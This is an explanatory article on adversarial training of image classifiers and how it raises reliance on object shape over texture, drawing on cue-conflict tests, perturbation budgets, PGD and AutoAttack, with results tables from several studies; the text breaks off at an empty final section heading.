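# Adversarial training and reliance on object shape in image classifiers

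## Adversarial training and the measurement of shape and texture use

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "tabby cat" or "container ship". It learns from labelled photographs, most often those of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers have extensively studied two peculiarities of these networks. A change too small for a person to notice can switch the label, and ordinary networks rely on surface texture, such as fur or feathers, where people rely on the object's shape. Adversarial training is the usual remedy for the first problem, and networks trained this way also tend to classify by shape more often than ordinary ones. Networks pushed towards shape by other means, however, usually gain little resistance to attack. Explaining this asymmetry requires precise definitions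 of both robustness and shape use.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a deliberately chosen, imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The same altered images tended to fool other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training images, so the quirks of a single network could not explain the errors.

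An adversarial example is an input changed, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Without a limit, an attacker could repaint a picture of a cat as a dog, and the classifier would be right to label it a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, and allow only changes δ whose size, or norm, is at most ε.

The two most common measures of the size of an adversarial change are the l∞ and l2 norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value (a colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue). The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures total size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the l∞ limit at 4/255 for ImageNet. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so every value can change by up to four steps. For CIFAR-10, a set of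 tiny photographs in ten classes, the limit is 8/255 in l∞ or 0.5 in l2.

Studies of shape on ImageNet often use an l2 budget of 3, as Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen do in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size, has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads this budget evenly can change each value by about 2/255. The attacker could instead change only nine values, taking them from black to full brightness. An l∞ budget of 4/255 rules out that attack but allows every value to change by 4/255, which gives an l2 norm of about 6. The two budgets therefore cover different sets of images, and robustness under one norm carries over only partly to the other.

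To find a harmful change within the budget, most researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. For an l∞ budget, one step of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here θ is the network's weights and x^t is the image after t steps. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and the attack moves every value by the step size α in that direction, regardless of the gradient's magnitude. The projection Π then replaces the result with the nearest image whose difference from the original is in S, the set of allowed changes. Under an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. A single sign-based step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign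 method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

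The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most for given weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the resulting value is near zero, no attack method can succeed on those images with changes in S.

In Chen and colleagues' setup, each training step uses a batch of 256 labeled photographs. With the network's weights held fixed, the computer runs seven PGD steps of length 0.5 on each photograph, within an l2 budget of 3. The steps could cover a total distance of 3.5, enough to reach the edge of the budget. The computer then makes an ordinary weight update using the perturbed photographs and their original labels. The perturbed copies are not reused, because they were the worst case for weights that have since changed. The seven attack steps and the weight update each need a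 forward and backward pass through the network, so a training step takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

The worst δ shifts whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this procedure minimises the stated objective. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient taken at the inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the outer value. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network components are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Support for the procedure is mostly empirical. When the team started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training.

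Adversarial training improves accuracy under attack but lowers it on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, while the same design trained on ordinary images labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network widely used in this literature. The standard copy got 76.1% of unaltered images right and 0.35% under attack, while the adversarially trained copy got 57.9% and 36.1%.

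### Robust accuracy, gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and budget used to measure it.

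The bound can be very loose. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it prevents an attacker from getting useful ones, for instance because it includes an operation with no derivative, adds randomness, or runs so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples that lie close by, and the network looks robust. Using attacks designed to get around these obstacles, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. They judged that adversarial training did not depend on masking, and their attacks did not overturn its results.

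They also listed signs that a network has probably defeated an attack without becoming robust: an attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than one that does, a single-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one, or an attack fails on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them.

Masking can also arise by accident when a network is overconfident. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the image is a sum of terms weighted by 1 minus the probability of the correct class and by the probabilities of the wrong classes. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, all these weights are almost 0, and the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show this on a published CIFAR-10 network.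 Under a PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy loss, the network kept 79.67% robust accuracy, close to its ordinary accuracy of 81.30%, but its true robust accuracy was at most 40.22%. Dividing the network's raw output scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, restored the gradients and made PGD far more effective.

That lower number came from AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein built in response. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

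- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its own step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss made of ratios of differences between output scores, which rescaling cannot flatten.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Across 49 published networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13. The drop was smaller for an ImageNet network tested at an l2 budget of 3, from a reported 35.1% to 28.3%. The 36.1% that Chen and colleagues measured with PGD alone is therefore probably somewhat too high as well.

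AutoAttack is appealing because it needs no tuning, so a badly chosen step size cannot make a network look more robust than it is. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark. However, it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop from their leaderboard, because no standard attack handles those reliably.

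Accuracy under attack has risen a good deal since 2020, when the ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested scored 27.6% at an l∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% at the same budget for Swin-L, a large adversarially trained transformer, and 79.7% on unaltered images. Much of the work on shape, however, concerns older and weaker convolutional networks.

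### Images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct label does not show which of them the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated these cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. Their definition of texture was a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which includes both elephant skin and a picture crammed with bottles.

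They gathered 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, clock and knife, and 48 texture images, three per category. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all labelled correctly. They then combined the object and texture images by style transfer, a technique that adjusts an image until its activations deep inside a network match those of one picture (the content) while the correlations among those activations match another's (the style). The result might be a cat with the texture of elephant skin. They made five of these cue-conflict images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, which leaves 1,200 in which shape and texture conflict.

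A network trained on ImageNet sorts images into 1,000 classes, many of them very specific, so its output must be converted to the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues assigned ImageNet classes to these categories using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat". In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the probability of a category is the average probability of its member classes. Adding the probabilities instead would bias the result towards dogs, because ImageNet has far more breeds of dog than kinds of knife.

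Ten people saw the same images in a laboratory. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and the viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. For the standard networks, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people were told to ignore shape and click on the texture, but a substantial share of their answers still matched the shape.

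The gap between people and networks is far too wide to be explained by differences in experimental set-up, but these may explain smaller differences between networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got 28.2% for their own AlexNet, compared with the 42.9% above. Changing only how they cropped the training photographs, from at random to around the centre, raised it to 37.5%.

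### Two ways of counting

The percentages above are shape bias scores:

$$\text{shape bias score} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

N_shape is the number of cue-conflict images that the network assigns to the shape category, and N_texture the number it assigns to the texture category. Images that it assigns to any of the other 14 categories drop out. Shape accuracy keeps them in the count:

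$$\text{shape accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Suppose a network gives 750 of the 1,200 images either their shape label or their texture label. This number is realistic, since the range for the six networks of Chen and colleagues was 669 to 877. If 528 of the 750 answers are shape labels, the shape bias score is 528/750, or 70%, and shape accuracy is 528/1,200, or 44%. When the network gives one of the two labels, it usually gives the shape label, but it still fails to name the shape in more than half of the images. Another network with half as many answers of each kind, 264 for shape and 111 for texture, would have the same shape bias score of 70% but a shape accuracy of 22%.

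Hermann and colleagues report both shape bias and shape accuracy, which they call "shape match". Their standard ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 19.5% and a shape accuracy of 11.7%. It gave the texture label to 48.4% of the images and neither label to the remaining 40% or so. Most later papers report only shape bias, which can rise because a network recognises more shapes or because it recognises fewer textures. Other papers also criticise the cue-conflict test, including *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025).

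### Training on images without useful texture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference for texture came from the training photographs, where texture is often enough to get the label right. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet by applying a fast form of style transfer once to each ImageNet picture, giving it the texture of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. This left the object's outline largely intact, and the picture kept its original label. They had used a different style transfer method to make the cue-conflict images, so a network could not do well on that test merely by getting used to one method's artefacts.

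A control experiment supports the claim that local texture is not enough to classify Stylized-ImageNet images. Networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reach 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 without this limit, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, reaches 79.0% on that dataset and 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet.

This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias score on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. It used no adversarial examples, so the result is a useful comparison for adversarial training. The model's top label was correct for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, down from 76.1%, but training on a mixture of stylised and ordinary pictures, followed by further training on ordinary ones, brought this back to 76.7%.

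The team also found that the network trained on stylised pictures coped better with most of the distortions they tried, such as noise and changes of contrast, and they credited its use of shape. Their results on ImageNet-C, a set of 15 common kinds of image corruption, complicate that explanation. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together cut the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, but training on stylised pictures alone raised it slightly, to 77.3. These corruptions are also not chosen to fool the network, whereas PGD searches for the change that most increases the network's loss, so good performance on noise does not show how well a shape-trained network would withstand an attack.

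This leaves open whether adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape, and whether greater reliance on shape, whatever its cause, makes a network harder to attack. The two questions need different experiments.

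## Cue-conflict scores before and after adversarial training

To find out whether adversarial training changes the cues a network relies on, researchers train one copy of an architecture normally and another adversarially, then test both on cue-conflict images. The outcome on ImageNet was not obvious in advance. Chen and colleagues noted that ImageNet contains about 150 species of four-legged animal, and that telling them apart pushes a network towards relying on fur and markings. An adversarially trained network could well have relied on them too.

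### Three matched pairs

Chen and colleagues downloaded the standard copies of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, already trained, from the software library PyTorch. They trained the three adversarial copies for 90 passes through ImageNet with an l2 budget of 3. All six networks then classified the 1,200 cue-conflict images. Each cell below gives the number for the standard copy first, then the number for the adversarially trained one.

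| Network | Unaltered images, % correct | Under PGD attack, % correct | Shape bias score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 → 39.8 | 0.2 → 22.3 | 26.4 → 65.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 → 43.6 | 0.1 → 31.2 | 25.1 → 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 57.9 | 0.4 → 36.1 | 22.2 → 70.4 |

The average cue-conflict score rose from 24.6% to 67.1% after adversarial training. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 17 to 26 percentage points, with the largest drop in GoogLeNet, and raised accuracy under attack by 22 to 36 points.

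Scores for standard AlexNets differ by more than 15 points between studies, so a gap of that size between networks from different sources would be weak evidence that adversarial training had an effect. The smallest rise in these pairs, however, is 39 points.

Low accuracy does not explain the rise in shape bias either. The standard AlexNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 have similar accuracy on unaltered photographs (56.5% and 57.9%), but their shape bias scores are 26.4% and 70.4%.

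### Shape accuracy in ResNets and transformers

All three of these architectures are convolutional, and Chen and colleagues used a single budget in a single norm. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2 (a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers) at nine l2 budgets and five l∞ budgets. They also tested XCiT, a family of transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The robust XCiT networks came in three sizes, all trained with an l∞ budget of 4/255.

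Gavrikov and colleagues report shape accuracy instead of the shape bias score. The table gives their results for the l∞ budget of 4/255. They had no standard-trained versions of the two larger transformers for comparison.

| Network | Unaltered images, % correct | Shape accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 → 52.5 | 19.6 → 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 → 63.9 | 17.4 → 43.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0 → 68.4 | 18.3 → 44.9 |
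| XCiT-S12 | 82.0 → 72.3 | 25.6 → 46.8 |
| XCiT-M12 | no standard copy; 74.0 | no standard copy; 47.3 |
| XCiT-L12 | no standard copy; 73.8 | no standard copy; 48.8 |
| People | | 77.6 |

An l2 budget of 3 gives nearly the same results for the ResNets, at 44.3%, 44.0% and 43.3%. Size makes little difference among the convolutional networks, which range from about 10 million to almost 70 million adjustable weights. The transformers end a few points higher, but XCiT-S12 also started higher, and it gained 21 points compared with 23 to 27 for the ResNets. Even the best of these networks scores almost 29 points below people.

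The two XCiT-S12 models are less closely matched than the other pairs. One research group trained the robust model, and the standard model came from another collection, so the two may differ in more than adversarial training.

### Why 44% and 70% agree

At the same l2 budget of 3, ResNet-50 scores 70.4% in Chen and colleagues' study and 44.0% in Gavrikov and colleagues'. Most of the gap comes from the studies' different denominators. The 70.4% is a share of the 669 to 877 images that received either the shape or the texture label, which is 471 to 617 shape answers, or 39% to 51% of all 1,200 images. The 44.0% is well inside that range. It is a share of all 1,280 images, including the 80 in which shape and texture agree, but this can shift the figure by only a few points.

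A cleaner check is to measure both shape accuracy and shape bias on the same network. Gavrikov and Keuper (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, 2024) measured the shape bias of ResNet-50s from the same public collection. The network with a shape accuracy of 44.0% has a shape bias of 65%. The remaining difference between this 65% and Chen and colleagues' 70.4% probably reflects separate training runs, since Chen and colleagues' network was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 57.9% against 62.8%.

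Both numbers together also make it possible to estimate how the number of texture answers changed. If each network labels nearly all of the 80 easy images correctly, then the standard ResNet-50 gives the shape label to about 150 of the 1,200 images with a conflict and the texture label to about 560. The adversarially trained network gives the shape label to about 490 and the texture label to about 265. These figures are rough, but they show that the score rose because the network gave about three times as many shape answers, not only because it recognised fewer textures. Each network still gives neither label to more than a third of the conflict images.

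People have a shape bias score of about 96% and a shape accuracy of 77.6%, so by the same arithmetic, about a fifth of their answers matched neither cue. Some cue-conflict images are hard to recognize, so 100% is not a realistic target for shape accuracy.

### How the score grows with the budget

If adversarial training causes the rise in shape bias, stronger training should cause a larger rise. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which compared 52 networks, including five ResNet-50s trained at l2 budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They found a "perfect relationship" between shape bias and the strength of adversarial training. The networks trained at the larger budgets also scored higher than nearly all the others, some of which were trained on hundreds of millions of images.

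Gavrikov and Keuper published the numbers for a finer series of budgets. Their networks share every training setting except those of the attacker. To measure robustness, they attacked each network with 40 steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of only 0.5/255, because a standard network has almost no accuracy left under a larger attack. The last column below is the accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy on unaltered images, which is roughly the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

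| Training budget | Unaltered images, % correct | Shape bias score, % | Under attack, % correct | Correct answers that survive, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ε = 0) | 75.8 | 21 | 18.9 | 25 |
| l2, 0.05 | 75.6 | 24 | 46.9 | 62 |
| l2, 0.1 | 74.8 | 28 | 53.8 | 72 |
| l2, 0.25 | 74.1 | 34 | 61.2 | 83 |
| l2, 0.5 | 73.2 | 41 | 64.3 | 88 |
| l2, 1 | 70.4 | 48 | 64.4 | 91 |
| l2, 3 | 62.8 | 65 | 59.5 | 95 |
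| l2, 5 | 56.1 | 69 | 53.6 | 96 |
| l∞, 0.5/255 | 73.7 | 37 | 65.1 | 88 |
| l∞, 1/255 | 72.0 | 45 | 66.4 | 92 |
| l∞, 2/255 | 69.1 | 54 | 65.3 | 94 |
| l∞, 4/255 | 63.9 | 62 | 61.2 | 96 |
| l∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 72 | 52.6 | 96 |

The network in the first row is a control. It went through the same training procedure with a budget of zero and scores 21%, the same as Gavrikov and Keuper measured for the original ResNet-50, so the procedure itself does not raise the score.

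From there the score keeps rising, and each doubling of the l∞ budget adds 8 to 10 points. The two norms give similar scores at similar accuracy. When accuracy on unaltered images is about 63%, the scores are 65% and 62%, and when it is about 55%, they are 69% and 72%. Even at the largest budget, the network scores more than 20 points below people.

Most of the gain in robust accuracy against this small attack comes before the shape bias score has risen much, and most of the rise in the score comes after robust accuracy has stopped improving. Between no adversarial training and an l2 budget of 0.05, robust accuracy rises by 28 points and the score by only 3. Between budgets of 1 and 5, the score rises by another 21 points while robust accuracy falls by almost 11. Gavrikov and Keuper describe the result as an inverted U, with the best robust accuracy at a score of about 50%.

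The size of the attack explains at least part of the peak. Changing every pixel value by 0.5/255 gives an l2 norm of about 0.76, and accuracy under attack is highest for networks trained with l2 budgets of 0.5 and 1. A network trained with a budget of 5 can withstand far larger changes than these, but it has lost 20 points of ordinary accuracy. It still correctly classifies 96% of the images it gets right without the attack. Under a stronger attack, the peak would presumably move towards larger budgets, and accuracy under attack and the score would rise together for longer.

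The attack was also fairly crude. Its step of 2/255 is four times the budget, so every step pushes each pixel value to one limit or the other. A finer search or AutoAttack might have caused more misclassifications, which would lower the accuracies under attack, perhaps unevenly, but would not affect the scores in the third column.

The 2021, 2023 and 2024 studies are not fully independent, because their ResNet-50s all come from a single collection that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. They therefore confirm the measurement on largely the same networks, with one training run per budget. Chen and colleagues' three networks and the XCiT transformers were trained separately, and the rise appears in every pair among them.

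### Agreement with human errors

A network could pick the shape label as often as people do and still fail on different images. To test for this, Geirhos and colleagues showed 90 people 17 sets of altered images in a laboratory, with each image visible for 200 milliseconds, and recorded 85,120 answers. Five sets are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and images in the style of a painting. The other twelve involve distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. They then checked whether each network got the same images right and wrong as the people did.

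Raw agreement is misleading here. A person and a network that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of images even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

Here c_obs is the share of images on which the person and the network are both right or both wrong, p_h and p_m are their respective accuracies, and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. A person who is right on 75% of images and a network that is right on 50% would agree on 50% of images by chance. If they agree on 62%, κ is 0.12/0.50, or 0.24. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

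Averaged over the 17 sets, the error consistency between ResNet-50 and people was 0.178 without adversarial training and 0.203, 0.224, 0.239 and 0.240 at l2 budgets of 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Gavrikov and colleagues found the same pattern in other architectures. At an l∞ budget of 4/255, error consistency rose from 0.186 to 0.226 for ResNet-18, from 0.192 to 0.240 for Wide ResNet-50-2, and from 0.195 to 0.241 for XCiT-S12. The largest transformer, XCiT-L12, reached only 0.227 despite having the highest shape accuracy of all.

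The effect is consistent in direction but weaker than on the cue-conflict score. Another ResNet-50 in the 2021 comparison, the standard PyTorch copy, had an error consistency of 0.208. The two ordinary ResNet-50s therefore differ by 0.030, about half the rise from adversarial training.

Raw agreement with people also barely changed. It was 65.4% for the ResNet-50 with a budget of zero, peaked at 66.9% and ended at 64.9% with a budget of 5. Meanwhile, average accuracy on the altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, which lowered the agreement expected by chance. Most of the increase in error consistency comes from this lower expectation. The strongly trained networks make more errors, but they are right or wrong together with people about as often as before, so their errors must fall more often on images that people also get wrong.

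The cue-conflict images are one of the 17 sets, and the shape category counts as the correct answer, so a network that gives more shape answers will tend to agree with people more on that set. This cannot explain the whole effect, because all sets count equally and even a rise of 0.3 on the cue-conflict images would add less than 0.02 to the average.

On other measures, the adversarially trained networks became less like people. ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 83.6% to 32.1% at an l2 budget of 3, compared with 66.1% for people. Geirhos and colleagues also found that rotating images by 90 degrees halved the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. On sketches, these networks still made errors much like those of standard networks and rather different from those of people. Training on far more images did more to close that gap. CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to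 match 400 million images with their captions, had the highest error consistency with people in the comparison, at 0.281.

### Newer networks

Most cue-conflict scores for adversarially trained networks still come from ResNets, although research on robust classifiers has moved on to larger transformers and modern convolutional designs. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Shape preference again rose significantly on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005), but not on a new set of images that they designed to separate the two cues more cleanly (p = 0.49).

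*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares adversarial training with a method in which the training images imitate the development of human vision from infancy. An adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than the developmentally trained networks, well below the human range, and took much longer to train. In an analysis of which images each network treated as similar, the adversarially trained network grouped images mainly by the scene around the object, as the standard network did, while the developmentally trained networks grouped them by the category of shape. Each result comes from a single trained network.

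The closest available evidence for ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows features from transformers, is accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture doesn't indicate the label. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports this accuracy for models trained with and without an l∞ attacker at 4/255. With adversarial training, ResNet-50 improved from 7.4% to 13.2% and ViT-B, a widely used transformer, from 10.9% to 22.2%, but ConvNeXt-L improved only from 23.9% to 25.2%. These accuracies are not shape bias scores, and a network can do better on stylised images without preferring shape when both cues are present. Still, they suggest that adversarial training helps less when a network already classifies images fairly well without texture.

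Standard versions of newer networks tend to start from a higher cue-conflict score. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) measured 34.8% for ConvNeXt-L and 18.1% for ResNet-101, both without adversarial training. A rise of at least 40 points, as in the older networks, would take ConvNeXt-L to about 75% or higher. The Stylized-ImageNet results give some reason to expect a smaller rise.

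Researchers usually make CLIP's image encoder robust by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished network further on adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes encoders fine-tuned this way that match human judgements of image similarity more closely than the standard encoders do. This closer match does not show whether an encoder relies on shape or texture, and the paper cites earlier work for the shape bias of robust networks.

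Fine-tuning by itself changes CLIP's cue-conflict score, so comparing an adversarially fine-tuned encoder with the original CLIP would not isolate the effect of the adversarial images. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's shape bias weakens after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning at a higher image resolution pushes the model further towards texture, while fine-tuning that keeps the original task of matching images to text preserves the shape bias. An adversarially fine-tuned CLIP might therefore score no higher than the original even if adversarial training had pushed it strongly towards shape. A fair test needs a third network, fine-tuned in the same way on unaltered images.

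### Which part of the training matters

In a well-matched pair, the architecture, photographs and labels are the same, so a large difference in score must come from the difference in training. This conclusion is quite secure for ResNet-50 because there is a control with a budget of zero and the score rises steadily with larger budgets. It is less secure for the transformers because there is only one loosely matched pair and one budget.

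Adversarial training differs from ordinary training in several ways. Every training image carries a perturbation, which may hide fine detail. An attack algorithm chooses the perturbation to increase the network's loss as much as possible at its current weights. The network may never train on an unaltered photograph, and its task is harder, so it fits the training images less well. Because all of these differences occur together, comparing an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one doesn't show which of them changes the cue-conflict score. One proposed explanation concerns the loss of high spatial frequencies, the rapid changes in brightness that make up fine texture.

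Gavrikov and Keuper's collection includes a ResNet-50 trained on images with added noise but without adversarial training. Its shape bias score is 51%, slightly higher than the 48% of the network adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 1. A large part of the rise is therefore possible without adversarial training. The two networks differ much more in robustness. Under the same small attack, the network trained on noise classifies 48.3% of images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 64.4%.

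## Tests on images with texture or outline removed

The cue-conflict test shows a network two cues at once and records which one decides the label. Other tests remove one cue and count how many images the network still classifies correctly. If adversarial training makes a network depend more on shape, removing texture should reduce its accuracy less than a standard network's, and removing the outline should reduce it more.

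*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* argues for testing networks by removing cues rather than setting them in conflict, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two cues without depending on it in ordinary photographs. However, no alteration removes only one cue. On 800 ImageNet images, a standard blur left 35% of the original fine detail and 66% of the edge structure, by the paper's measure. A filter that smooths surfaces and spares strong edges left 52% of the fine detail and 80% of the edge structure. Cutting the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces kept all of the fine detail and 18% of the edge structure.

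Shuffling also breaks up more than the overall outline. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy on a 3 by 3 grid, which already scatters the outline, but only 28% on a 6 by 6 grid. The network seems to need medium-sized parts such as a head or a wheel, so a fall in accuracy on finely shuffled images doesn't show that a network was using the whole outline.

### Three alterations and an underfitted control

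In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) ran the first systematic tests of this kind on adversarially trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels) and Caltech-256 (30,607 larger photographs in 257 categories). On each dataset they trained eleven ResNet-18 networks, nine of them adversarially, with different attacks and perturbation budgets.

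The tenth copy is a standard network, and the eleventh is a control for low accuracy. Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, and that alone might change how it handles altered ones. The control is therefore a network trained on ordinary images that underfits them, so its accuracy on unaltered images is about as low as that of the adversarially trained copies.

None of the networks saw altered images during training. The team then altered the test images in three ways:

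- Style transfer gives each image the texture of a randomly chosen painting, as in Stylized-ImageNet.
- Saturation pushes every pixel value towards black or white.
- Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pieces and rearranges them at random.

The first two should remove texture and the third should remove shape. CIFAR-10 images are too small for style transfer and shuffling, so the team only saturated those. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1, saturation at level p gives

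$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 8 a light grey of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = 1,024 it becomes 0.998, so the image looks like a harsh photocopy. This removes texture in areas that are clearly light or clearly dark. It strengthens texture in mid-grey areas, where neighbouring values of 0.49 and 0.51 end up almost black and almost white.

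### Results on Caltech-256

Zhang and Zhu score each network only on images it labels correctly before alteration. The last three columns below give the percentage of those images it still labels correctly afterwards. The attack is 40 steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images, % correct | Under attack, % correct | Stylised, % kept | Saturated (p = 1,024), % kept | Shuffled (4 by 4), % kept |
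|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 0 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| Underfitted | 69.0 | 0 | 9.8 | 23.1 | 33.4 |
| l∞, 1/255 | 79.1 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| l∞, 2/255 | 76.5 | 7.5 | 21.9 | 37.8 | 30.8 |
| l∞, 4/255 | 72.2 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 45.5 | 26.5 |
| l∞, 8/255 | 66.4 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 51.9 | 20.1 |
| l2, 8 | 69.8 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 49.3 | 22.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the underfitted network and the one adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 8, because they are almost equally accurate on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network still correctly classifies more than twice as many stylised and saturated images as the underfitted one, but a third fewer shuffled images, and low accuracy cannot explain these differences.

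Underfitting explains part of the result on shuffled images. The standard network still classifies 51.5% of them correctly and the most strongly adversarially trained one 20.1%, a gap of 31 points. The underfitted network, which has had no adversarial training, scores 18 points lower than the standard one. Comparing only a standard and an adversarially trained network would therefore overstate how much the adversarially trained one depends on shape.

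All nine adversarially trained networks still classify between 19.8% and 22.5% of the stylised images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet the figure is 15% to 21%, compared with about 7% for both the standard and the underfitted network. Adversarial training improves the results, but every network misclassifies most stylised images.

The Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet networks all started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the tests don't show what each kind of training would produce from scratch.

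### Stylised accuracy and robustness do not rise together

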